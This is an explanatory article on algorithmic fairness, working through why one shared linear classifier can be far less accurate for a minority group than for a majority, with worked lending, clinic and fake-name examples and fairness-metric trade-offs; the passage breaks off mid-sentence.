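# Why one linear classifier can be less accurate for one group than for another, and whether that is unfair

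## What a shared linear rule is

A linear classifier is a rule for sorting cases into yes and no. It multiplies each known fact about a case (a feature) by a number that reflects its importance (a weight), adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum reaches a fixed cutoff. Banks use such rules to grant or refuse loans.

When features relate differently to the outcome in two groups of people, a single linear rule for both can be right nearly all the time about one group and no more often than a coin toss about the other. This can happen even though a separate linear rule for each group would do well. Computer scientists have written about this since at least 2014, and people still disagree about whether it is unfair.

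### A line on a sheet of paper

A credit scorecard is a simple example of a linear classifier. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) includes a small one based on monthly income and the number of times an applicant has paid 30 to 59 days late. An income between 3,000 and 5,000 subtracts 3 points, and one above 10,000 adds 5. A clean payment record adds 8 points, one late payment subtracts 13, and two or more subtract 29. Each income band is a separate feature, equal to 1 for people in it and 0 for everyone else, and the points are the weights. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has never paid late scores −3 + 8 = 5, while one who earns 12,000 and has paid late once scores 5 − 13 = −8. With a cutoff of zero, only the applicant with the lower income gets the loan.

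Without the bands, the whole rule can be drawn on a graph, with monthly income in thousands on the horizontal axis, the number of late payments on the vertical axis, and each applicant as a dot. In this example, the weight on income is 1, the weight on late payments is −2, and the cutoff is 3. An applicant with an income of 6 and one late payment scores 6 − 2 = 4 and gets the loan. A second late payment lowers the score to 2, and the lender refuses. The dots that score exactly 3 lie on a straight line through (3, 0), (5, 1) and (7, 2). This line is the decision boundary, which separates the applicants who get the loan from those who are refused.

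The weights set the tilt of the line, so that here each late payment offsets 2,000 in monthly income. The cutoff moves the line without changing its tilt. This difference matters a great deal once there are two groups. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface, but the arithmetic stays the same.

The most common version in banking is logistic regression. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes it and its close relatives as still dominant in predicting who will default. People like it mainly because they can see how it works. It takes the weighted sum z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … and turns it into an estimated probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability rises whenever z rises, so a lender who approves everyone with at least a 70% estimated chance of repaying is approving everyone whose z is at least about 0.85, and the boundary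 is still a straight line.

### Training counts heads

A person can choose weights by hand, but lenders usually get them by training. Software goes through past cases with known outcomes and looks for the line that would have made the fewest errors. Finding that line exactly is often too hard to compute, as Roth (2023) explains in *What is Machine Learning?*, the slides for a 2016 talk, so in practice the software minimises a substitute for the error count. Logistic regression uses one that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Training is deliberately restricted to simple rules such as lines, because a lookup table of every past applicant would make no errors on past cases but would be useless for a new applicant.

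Each past case counts once toward a rule's overall error, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. In the notation of *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), the overall error of a rule h is R(h) = Σ π_G R_G(h), where π_G is the share of people in group G and R_G(h) is the rule's error within that group.

Suppose 900 past applicants come from group A and 100 from group B, and training must choose between two lines. It chooses the one that makes the fewest errors over everyone taken together, which is called the pooled optimum. The first line misclassifies 2% of A and 50% of B, which makes 18 + 50 = 68 errors. The second misclassifies 10% of each group, which makes 90 + 10 = 100, so training chooses the first. If there had been 500 people in each group, the first line would have made 260 errors and the second 100, and training would have chosen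 the second. The two cases differ only in the sizes of the groups, not in how people in either group repay. The pooled optimum tends to favour the larger group.

### How two groups can differ

A group is any set of people that someone has reason to compare with another. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) concentrate on categories that have been the basis for unjustified treatment in the past. In United States law, these include race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. They also warn that the choice of groups determines what an analyst can find, and that classifying people too coarsely or inaccurately can itself do harm.

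Two groups can differ in how their features are distributed. For example, one group may have lower incomes. They can also differ in how those features relate to the outcome. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) expresses this relationship with a labelling function for each group, y₀(x) and y₁(x), which gives the probability of a positive outcome at each feature value x. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome. It equals the average of the labelling function over the group's members, so it depends on both the feature distribution and the labelling function.

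Suppose a lender predicts repayment from one feature, whether the applicant has ever paid late. In group A, 80% of applicants have a clean record. Of those, 95% will repay the loan, and of the rest 45% will, so the base rate is 85%. In group B, only half have a clean record, but applicants with the same record repay at the same rates as in A. The base rate is 70%, lower than in A only because the feature distribution differs. In group C, 80% have a clean record and 95% of those repay, as in A, but members get their wages irregularly, and 90% of those who have paid late still repay the loan. The base rate is 94%.

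A lender who decides by the odds of repayment and weighs both kinds of mistake equally should refuse a late payer from A and approve a late payer from C. A lender who looks only at the payment record must give both applicants the same answer.

### Shared, parallel or separate

There are three ways to draw lines for two groups. Here x₁ and x₂ are the features, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, t is the cutoff, and g is the group, equal to 0 or 1.

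With a *shared rule* the answer is yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ t

for everybody. There is one line on the sheet. Wang and colleagues call such a rule group-blind, since g appears nowhere in it.

With *shared weights and group cutoffs*, group membership enters as one more feature with a weight v of its own:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + vg ≥ t.

The cutoff is t for members of group 0 and t − v for members of group 1, so the sheet now has two parallel lines. A data scientist gets this result by adding a column for group to the table and training as before. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, call the result coupled. They point out that every other feature still has the same weight for everyone, so the extra column cannot help when a feature predicts the outcome in opposite directions in the two groups.

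With *separate rules* each group has its own weights as well as its own cutoff:

w₁(g)x₁ + w₂(g)x₂ ≥ t(g).

Each group's line can now have any slope. Dwork and colleagues call these separate classifiers decoupled, and Wang and colleagues call them split. Dwork and colleagues note that a single linear formula can express both rules if it also contains the product of g with every other feature, since those products let each weight change with the group.

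More flexible rules need more data. With two features, a shared rule has three numbers to estimate, the parallel lines have four, and separate rules have six. Each separate rule uses only its own group's past cases, so a small group's rule may be based on very few.

A group-blind formula has no entry for the group, but its other entries can still carry information about the group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that scores résumés for a programming job. The age at which someone started programming is relevant to the work and also correlates with gender. With hundreds of such features, a model can reconstruct group membership without anyone intending it, and a group-blind formula can then behave much like one that includes the group. Two or three features leave little room for this, so group-blindness is cleaner in small examples than in a real lender's data.

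### Real names and fake names

*How big data is unfair* (Hardt, 2014), an essay for a general audience, is an early statement of the whole problem. Its example is a social network that wants to sort user names into real and fake. Among white Americans, a rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile, so a sensible rule for recognising real names puts a positive weight on how common a name is. In some other ethnic groups, names are far more diverse, and a real name may well be unique. How common a name is can therefore count towards "real" in the majority but against it in the minority.

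The example was based on real events. Google, Facebook and other companies had tried to block people with uncommon names, which they presumed were invented. The dispute became known as the Nymwars.

Hardt then describes two things an error rate of 5% could mean. The errors might be ordinary uncertainty, spread evenly over everybody, or the classifier might be perfect on most names and wrong about half of the ethnic ones. The second case produces a 5% error rate if people with ethnic names are a tenth of the users. On a yes-or-no question, an error rate of 50% is what tossing a coin would give. Hardt compares this to a college that tosses a coin for its minority applicants while it studies everyone else's file with care, and calls such a classifier blatantly unfair however high its overall accuracy.

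The 5% is hypothetical. Hardt had no measurements of a real name classifier, and the essay shows only that a classifier with good overall accuracy can do no better than a coin toss for one group, not that this happens often. The example still gives a reason to report accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, for each group as well as overall. This is easy to do, and Barocas and colleagues also recommend it in their textbook.

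The obvious remedy is to train a separate classifier for each group, but Hardt saw three obstacles. Someone would have to ask about the protected characteristic and act on it, which many people find objectionable in itself. Minorities overlap and their boundaries are vague, so it may be unclear whose rule applies to whom. Finding a good combination of two lines is also a much harder computation than finding one, though this obstacle applies when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, so the software must discover the groups and the lines together. A lender who has the group on file can split the records by group and train a classifier on each set. Researchers still work on the case where groups are unrecorded, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes an analysis of a single linear classifier that shares its weights across two subgroups.

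### The refused borrowers

Two years after Hardt's essay, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania's law school included a picture of the same problem in lending. *Semester on Fairness and Algorithms at Penn* (Roth, 2016), by the Penn computer scientist Aaron Roth, announced the talk for 22 September 2016. The talk introduced machine learning and the ways it can discriminate without anyone intending it.

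The picture plots loan applicants by their score on the SAT, the American college admission test, and their number of credit cards. A plus marks a person who repaid a loan, a minus marks a person who did not, and two colours distinguish two populations. The smaller population is more creditworthy but has consistently lower SAT scores. The single line with the fewest errors separates the pluses from the minuses in the larger population, but it puts every member of the smaller one on the wrong side, so the bank refuses them all. If, for illustration, 80% of them would have repaid, the bank is right about only 20% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a separate line for each population, the bank could tell good risks from bad in both.

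*The Usefulness—and Possible Dangers—of Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), which gives an account of the talk, explains the picture with an example about tutoring. A wealthy population hires SAT tutors and a poor one does not, so the wealthy have higher scores without being any more likely to repay. A score of 1,200 therefore indicates a different chance of repayment in each group, which means the labelling functions differ. If tutoring only added the same number of points to every tutored score, two parallel lines would be enough, because shifting one group's line by that number would cancel the effect. If tutoring also made scores a poorer guide to who repays, the lines would need different slopes too, and only fully separate rules would work.

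Roth writes in his slides that, without the group in the formula, "optimizing accuracy fits the majority population." The slides also list other ways a classifier can go wrong. Records may show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Small groups supply few examples to learn from. These are real problems, but they are faults in the data. The tutoring problem would remain even with unlimited, accurate records, because it comes from using one line for two groups that need different ones.

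Roth's picture, like the example in Hardt's essay, is invented to show what can happen. Mathematicians have proved how inaccurate a single line can be forced to be, and under what conditions. Other researchers have trained shared and separate rules on the same data and compared their errors. Colleges, courts and hospitals also have a long record of applying the same formula to everyone. Whether a gap in accuracy wrongs the people the rule classifies less accurately is a moral and legal question.

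## How accuracy is compared between groups

Suppose a clinic uses a linear classifier to choose which patients to send for further tests for a disease. The classifier is right when it flags a patient who is ill (a true positive) or passes over one who is healthy (a true negative). It is wrong when it flags a healthy patient (a false positive) or passes over an ill one (a false negative).

Say the clinic has 1,000 older patients, half of whom are ill, and 1,000 younger ones, a tenth of whom are ill. One shared rule gives these invented results:

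| | Older, ill | Older, healthy | Younger, ill | Younger, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 450 | 30 | 810 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

| Measure | What it divides | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions, out of all patients | 80% | 88% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | healthy patients flagged, out of all healthy patients | 10% | 10% |
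| False negative rate (FNR) | ill patients missed, out of all ill patients | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | ill patients flagged, out of all flagged patients | 87.5% | about 44% |

The two error rates are the chances of a mistake given the patient's true condition. Positive predictive value is the chance that a patient is ill given that the clinic flagged them. For younger patients that chance is below one half, so most of those the clinic flags are healthy.

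Calibration applies to the probability that a rule such as logistic regression estimates, before any cutoff is applied. If a score is calibrated within a group, 30% of the group's members with a score of 30% turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses this definition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser one, which requires only that the same score go with the same chance of the outcome in both groups. A score of 30% that meant a 40% chance of illness in both groups would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

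### Gaps, ratios and floors

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) notes that, with two groups, researchers most often define fairness by the difference in a measure between the groups. With more than two, the accuracy gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, the formula Alsayed (2026) gives in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*.

Dividing one group's error rate by the other's can give a very different impression from subtracting one from the other. Accuracies of 98% and 99% are one point apart, but the first group's error rate is twice the second's. Accuracies of 60% and 61% are also one point apart, but the error rates, 40% and 39%, are nearly the same. The best-known use of a ratio is the "80% rule" from American legal writing, which compares how often two groups get the favourable answer, whether or not the answers are correct.

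Worst-group accuracy ignores the distance between groups and looks only at the lowest figure. The shared rule that makes this figure as high as possible is the minimax rule. It need not be the rule with the smallest gap. Take the lender with 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and add a third line to the two it could choose from:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Total errors | Accuracy gap | Worst-group accuracy |
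|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 2% | 50% | 68 | 48 points | 50% |
| Second line | 10% | 10% | 100 | 0 points | 90% |
| Third line | 8% | 9% | 81 | 1 point | 91% |

The first line is the pooled optimum, the second has the smallest accuracy gap between the groups, and the third is the minimax rule. The third line is more accurate than the second for both groups, but anyone who judges by the gap alone would pick the second.

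Equalized odds compares the two kinds of error separately. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as every group having the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate (100% minus the false negative rate). They also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the same true positive rate. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to.

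Equalized odds makes accuracy equal across groups among the ill and among the healthy, but it does not guarantee equal overall accuracy, although Hardt, Price and Srebro write that it makes accuracy "equally high in all demographics". The clinic's rule satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its overall accuracy is eight points higher for younger patients.

### Where the eight points come from

A group's error rate is an average of its two kinds of error, weighted by how many people are exposed to each. With p for the base rate,

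error = (1 − p) × FPR + p × FNR = FPR + p × (FNR − FPR).

For the older patients this gives 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%, and for the younger ones 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 12%. When two groups have identical error rates of both kinds, their accuracies therefore differ by

(difference in base rates) × (FNR − FPR),

which here is 0.4 × 20% = 8 points. The clinic's rule misses ill patients more often than it flags healthy ones, and more of the older patients are ill. An ill patient has the same chance of a mistake in either group, and so does a healthy one. If the false positive and false negative rates were equal to each other, the base rates would make no difference at all.

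Two groups can also fare very differently when the classifier is equally accurate for both. Suppose half of each group is ill. In the first group, the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people and misses 30% of the ill. In the second, it wrongly flags 30% of the healthy people and misses 10% of the ill. It is 80% accurate for both groups, but an ill person in the first group is three times as likely to be missed.

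If the clinic flagged nobody, it would classify 90% of the younger patients correctly, two percentage points more than with its actual rule, but only 50% of the older ones. A group with a low base rate can show high accuracy even under a useless rule, because few of its members are positive cases. For such a group, "no better than chance" should mean no better than always giving the more common answer, not just no better than a coin toss.

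Accuracy is a better guide when the number of yeses is fixed. Dwork and colleagues show that, as a share of everyone in the group,

false positives = (error + share flagged − base rate) / 2.

For the younger patients this is (12% + 16% − 10%) / 2 = 9%, which matches the 90 healthy people flagged out of 1,000. A similar formula gives the false negatives. So if two rules flag the same number of people in a group, the more accurate one makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. A clinic that can test only 160 younger patients can therefore use accuracy to choose between rules that each flag 160.

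### Measures that cannot all be equal

When the base rates differ, a clinic can almost never make a flag mean the same thing in both groups while also keeping mistakes equally common, though it would be natural to want both.

Of all the people in a group, a share p × (1 − FNR) are true positives and a share (1 − p) × FPR are false positives. Among flagged people, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives Chouldechova's formula:

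FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. If the clinic wanted 87.5% of its flags to be correct in both age groups, while still missing 30% of the ill patients in each, it would have to wrongly flag only 1.1% of healthy younger patients, compared with 10% of healthy older ones. Apart from equal base rates, the only useful exception is a rule that never flags a healthy person, because its false positive rate is zero in every group. Chouldechova derived this result to explain a dispute over a risk score for criminal defendants.

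Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for scores. They wanted calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. Let x be the average score of the healthy and y that of the ill. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of ill people, so its average score is p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

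Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1. In that case every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1, so prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

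Both proofs apply to any kind of rule, so the same conflict would arise with separate lines for the two groups or with a committee of doctors. A difference in one of these measures is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the groups needed different lines.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied the best possible predictor, with representative data, under several patterns of difference between groups. They found that this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups under any of these patterns, even when it takes group membership into account.

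Pfohl and colleagues suggest an extra check. An analyst reweights the whole population so that its features are distributed as they are in one group, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group itself. If the two agree, the group's different mix of features accounts for the performance gap. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The mix of features explained much of the gap in predicting who earns over $50,000, but generally not the gap in predicting who has public health insurance. They caution that a badly fitted model can also pass the check.

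### How much of a gap is chance

The percentages so far have been exact. In practice an analyst measures accuracy on a sample of people, and a different sample would give a slightly different figure. If a rule's true accuracy is a and the sample has n people, the measured accuracy typically differs from a by about √(a(1 − a)/n), which is called the standard error.

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 85% in both groups, and the analyst tests it on 200 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. The standard errors of the two measured accuracies are 2.5 and 0.8 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so the analyst could easily measure a gap of 4 points when the true accuracies are equal.

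Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the analyst knew the larger group's accuracy exactly, the margin would shrink only from 5.2 points to 4.9. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,900 people from the smaller group.

The error rates are harder to estimate than accuracy, because each one uses only part of the group. In a group of 200 with a base rate of 10%, the false negative rate is calculated from only 20 people. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, reports a true positive rate of 67% for the 42 people in its test data whose gender was unknown, with a 95% interval from 44% to 88%. Recalibrating the scores raised the group's measured false positive rate from 12.5% to 29%, but the intervals around those two figures overlap.

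Many audits ignore all this and compare a single measured figure with a fixed limit. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They propose a statistical test whose threshold depends on the size of the group. They apply it to the rate of favourable decisions and show that the approach extends to other measures. They also calculate when a group is too small to test. If a rule refuses 90% of everybody, the test can't detect that the rule disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if it refuses all of them.

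Dividing people by several characteristics at once, such as sex, age and ethnicity, quickly produces small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, gives an uncertainty interval for each subgroup's accuracy. The gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy also grows as more groups are compared. If a rule is exactly 85% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the sample includes 50 people from each, the best and worst measured accuracies will typically differ by about 19 points by chance alone, with the worst around 75%.

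A statistical test prevents false alarms but can miss real gaps, especially in small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw differences with intervals, group sizes and the smallest gap the data could have revealed, and treating a small group with no detectable gap as an open question. That seems right to me, because failing to detect a gap in a group of 5 is almost no evidence that there isn't one.

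### What people report

Many developers don't use fairness measures. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 influential papers on models that predict heart disease or severe COVID-19. Some compared a model's performance between groups, such as men and women, but none used a fairness measure. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with people who build AI systems. Some of their teams measured differences between groups directly, while others inferred fairness from overall accuracy or similar figures. Overall figures can't reveal differences between groups. For example, the lender's first line is correct for 93% of all applicants but only about half of group B.

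In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), Matos, Van Calster and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers, and 61 of the measures compare groups rather than individuals. The papers rarely gave confidence intervals or considered how many people a comparison needs.

Matos and colleagues advise against using the accuracy gap in medicine, because it mixes the two kinds of error and depends on a cutoff that may have no clinical basis. They also advise against equalized odds as a single figure, and prefer to show the true positive and false positive rates side by side. The clinic's figures support the first point, since the group with the higher accuracy is the one where most flags are wrong. Accuracy is still a reasonable summary when both kinds of mistake are about equally serious and the base rates are similar,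 and it shows how many mistakes a single line has to make. But it should not appear alone. Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over equality regardless of the consequences.

### Training a rule to close the gap

A gap can be a useful warning and still be a bad thing to train for. Dwork and colleagues show why with a short piece of algebra. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates in two groups, and suppose that training minimises

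(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the gap matters compared with the errors themselves. The difference between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum, so the same expression equals

2λ × max(e₁, e₂) + (1 − 2λ)(e₁ + e₂).

Once λ exceeds 1/2, the factor (1 − 2λ) is negative. If the worse-off group's error stays where it is, the total now improves whenever the other group's error goes up. Suppose the errors are 10% and 30%, and the only available change is to raise the 10% to 30%:

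| λ | Value at 10% and 30% | Value at 30% and 30% | Effect of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | penalised |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | makes no difference |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | rewarded |

Closing a gap this way, by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, is called levelling down. The name comes from a philosophical argument against valuing equality for its own sake, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp.

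At λ = 1/2 the expression equals the larger of the two errors, so minimising it over shared rules gives the minimax rule. The better-served group's error can still rise to 30% without changing the expression's value. A trainer who wants to avoid this pointless harm has to set λ slightly below 1/2 or break ties in favour of fewer errors.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with a teacher who has one semester to bring a weaker group of students up to the level of a stronger one. If no curriculum can do that, a teacher who puts too much weight on the gap will choose a curriculum that deliberately misteaches the stronger students. The gap may still be a good sign of unfairness that perhaps began long before the class. Dwork and colleagues also allow that some settings call for equality above all, even if that means using a lottery.

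Requiring equalized odds can have the same effect. Hardt and colleagues describe a way to impose it on a finished rule by randomly changing some of its answers, at different rates for each group. Suppose half of each group is ill, and the rule correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy in group A, but only 70% of each in group B. Random changes cannot make the rule more accurate for B. The solution with the fewest errors is to reverse a random quarter of A's answers, which lowers A's accuracy to 70% as well. Hardt and colleagues argue that this puts the burden of poor classification on the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about B. Until that happens, the requirement makes decisions less accurate for A without making them more accurate for B.

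Rules based only on the worst-off group avoid this incentive. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares the two approaches in a model where a decision maker accepts or rejects people from two groups. In this model, giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers either group's rate.

A legal settlement shows how a target of this kind works outside a model, although it concerns advertising, not accuracy. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make the audience for each housing advertisement more closely resemble, by sex and estimated race, the people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta can comply by showing advertisements to fewer people in the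 better-served groups, without any group gaining. When they ran identical advertisements with and without Meta's system, the system reduced the differences but raised the cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They then tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less.

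## What one line can do for two mirror-image groups

Two groups are mirror images when a feature that counts towards yes in one group counts just as strongly towards no in the other, and the groups are otherwise alike. No real groups are exact mirror images, but the case is useful because neither group is harder to classify than the other. Any gap in accuracy must therefore come from using one rule for both, and its size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

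### A feature with its sign reversed

Dwork and colleagues give the simplest case. Each person has one feature, x₁, which is either positive or negative. The outcome has the same sign as x₁ in the majority and the opposite sign in the minority. Anyone who knows a person's group can predict the outcome perfectly from x₁.

Suppose the majority has 900 people and the minority has 100, and half of each group has the positive outcome. The shared rule with the fewest errors predicts the positive outcome when x₁ is above zero. It classifies all 900 members of the majority correctly and all 100 members of the minority incorrectly.

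Moving the cutoff doesn't solve this. Two people with the same x₁ must get the same answer, and if they come from different groups, that answer is right for one and wrong for the other. So if x₁ has the same distribution in both groups, the two accuracies always add up to 100%. No shared rule can then be more than 50% accurate for the worse-served group, and answering yes for everyone reaches that limit.

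Dwork and colleagues show that adding a column for group doesn't lift both groups above 50% accuracy either. The column gives the minority its own cutoff, c, but both groups still share the weight on x₁. If that weight is positive, as the majority needs, the rule says yes to people in the minority who are above c, but the people who should get a yes are those below zero. If c is above zero, the rule is right only about people between zero and c, who should get a no and do. If c is below zero, it is right only about people between c and zero, who should get a yes and do. Moving c all the way up or down makes the rule right about one half of the minority and wrong about the other, so no cutoff gets the minority above 50%. If the weight is negative, the majority has the same problem.

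| Rule | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Shared weight with group cutoffs | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Separate rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule raises the minority's accuracy from zero to the 50% in the table only by giving every member the same answer. That figure depends on the base rate. If 70% of the minority had the positive outcome, predicting yes for everyone in the group would be right about 70% of the time, and no other cutoff would do better. So group cutoffs cannot be more accurate for the minority than always predicting its more common outcome.

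Adding the product of group and x₁ as a column does work, because it in effect gives each group its own rule. The classifier is then right about all 1,000 people.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, the first version of the same paper, imagine a complaint from the badly served group. Its members could point to another classifier that is more accurate for them and accepts just as many of them, so their standing relative to other groups stays the same. In the example above, the shared rule accepts 50 members of the minority, all wrongly, and the reversed rule would accept the other 50 instead. The majority's results would not change, and the only people to lose anything would be the 50 accepted by mistake. So it is hard to defend the shared rule here by saying it protects anyone else's chances, though someone could still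 object to sorting people by group at all.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives an example of how a feature could be perfectly reversed between two groups. In one culture, adults steer the most talented students towards science and engineering and the less talented towards finance. In another culture, they do the opposite. An organisation that wants talented people and doesn't know about the difference might recruit economics students from both. If half the students in each culture study economics, it selects the same share from each, so comparing selection rates reveals no problem. But it gets the talented half of one culture and the less talented half of the other. The paper uses the example to argue that equal selection rates are not enough for fairness, and it attributes the errors to ignoring which culture a student comes from.

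### Moving the minus sign

The proof that mirror-image groups are equally easy to classify is simple and does not require such neat features.

Suppose that every person in group A has a counterpart in group B with the same outcome and the same features, except that x₁ has the opposite sign. Write M for the operation that flips this sign, so that M(x₁, x₂) = (−x₁, x₂). A rule with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the counterpart in B a score of

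w₁(−x₁) + w₂x₂ = (−w₁)x₁ + w₂x₂.

The minus sign can belong to the feature or to the weight, and the score is the same either way. So the rule with weights w gives a member of B exactly the answer that the rule with weights Mw gives the counterpart in A. Counting the correct answers over the whole group gives

accuracy in B under w = accuracy in A under Mw.

For example, with weights (2, 1), a person in A with features (3, 1) scores 6 + 1 = 7. Their counterpart in B, with features (−3, 1), scores −6 + 1 = −5. The flipped weights (−2, 1) also give the person in A a score of −5.

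If the best rule for A is 93% accurate, reversing the sign of its weight on each flipped feature gives a rule that is 93% accurate for B. No rule can do better for B, because reversing the same signs in a better rule would give one that beats the best rule for A. This holds for any cutoff, any number of flipped features and any amount of overlap between people with positive and negative outcomes.

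Two mirror-image groups are equally hard to predict. Counterparts have the same outcome, so the base rates are equal, and the records are equally informative once the rule is reflected for one of the groups. A gap in accuracy between them therefore can't come from noisier records or a base rate closer to a half, the explanations people often suggest. Under weights w, the gap is the difference between the accuracy of w and the accuracy of Mw in group A.

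Giving no weight to the flipped features always closes the gap, because Mw and w are then the same, and so are the accuracies. With only one feature, this leaves a rule that gives everyone the same answer, but with more features the rule may still be useful.

### One mirrored feature and one ordinary one

In Hardt's example of real and fake names, how common a name is serves as a mirrored feature, because a common name suggests a real account in the majority and a fake one in the minority. Suppose the website also looks at account age, and that older accounts are more likely to be real in both groups.

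*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* includes a model of this kind that classifies photographs. A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds can learn to rely on the background, since waterbirds usually appear in front of water. The background indicates the right class in most photographs but the wrong one in the few that show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

In the model, half the cases in each group are positive. Among cases with the same group and outcome, the two features are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In both groups, the ordinary feature averages μc for positive cases and −μc for negative ones. The mirrored feature averages μs for positive cases and −μs for negative ones in the majority, and the reverse in the minority. A rule with weights w₁ on the mirrored feature and w₂ on the ordinary one predicts a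 positive outcome if the score is above zero.

A positive case in the majority scores w₁μs + w₂μc on average. Independent variations add up as squares, so the standard deviation of the scores is ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²). The rule gets the case right if its score is above zero, and the chance of this depends only on how many standard deviations the average is above zero. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. Then

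majority error = Φ(−(w₁μs + w₂μc)/‖w‖),

minority error = Φ(−(−w₁μs + w₂μc)/‖w‖).

Negative cases give the same result by symmetry. The two formulas differ only in the sign of w₁, as expected from the flipping argument.

The paper's example uses μs = 2 and μc = 1, which makes the mirrored feature twice as informative as the ordinary one. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's formulas.

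The best weights for the majority are (2, 1). Majority cases have an average score of 4 + 1 = 5, which is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the rule is 98.7% accurate for them. Minority cases average −4 + 1 = −3, which is 1.34 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the same rule is only 9.0% accurate for them. If the website reversed every answer it gave to the minority, it would be 91.0% accurate for that group. Changing the weights to (−2, 1) would raise the minority's accuracy to 98.7%.

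To find the minimax rule, note that the weight on the mirrored feature helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other. For the worse-served group, the average is therefore

(w₂μc − |w₁|μs)/‖w‖

standard deviations above zero. Any weight on the mirrored feature, positive or negative, makes this smaller. The best choice is w₁ = 0, which leaves μc, or 1 in the example. The minimax rule ignores names, judges accounts only by their age, and is 84.1% accurate for both groups. It is 14.6 points less accurate than separate rules.

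This loss grows with the strength of the mirrored feature. If μs were 0.5, separate rules would be 86.8% accurate and the loss would be 2.7 points. At μs = 1, the loss would be 8.0 points. The loss cannot exceed 15.9 points in this example, because a rule that uses account age alone is always 84.1% accurate.

The software doesn't aim for the minimax rule unless somebody asks it to. The pooled optimum depends on how many accounts come from the minority:

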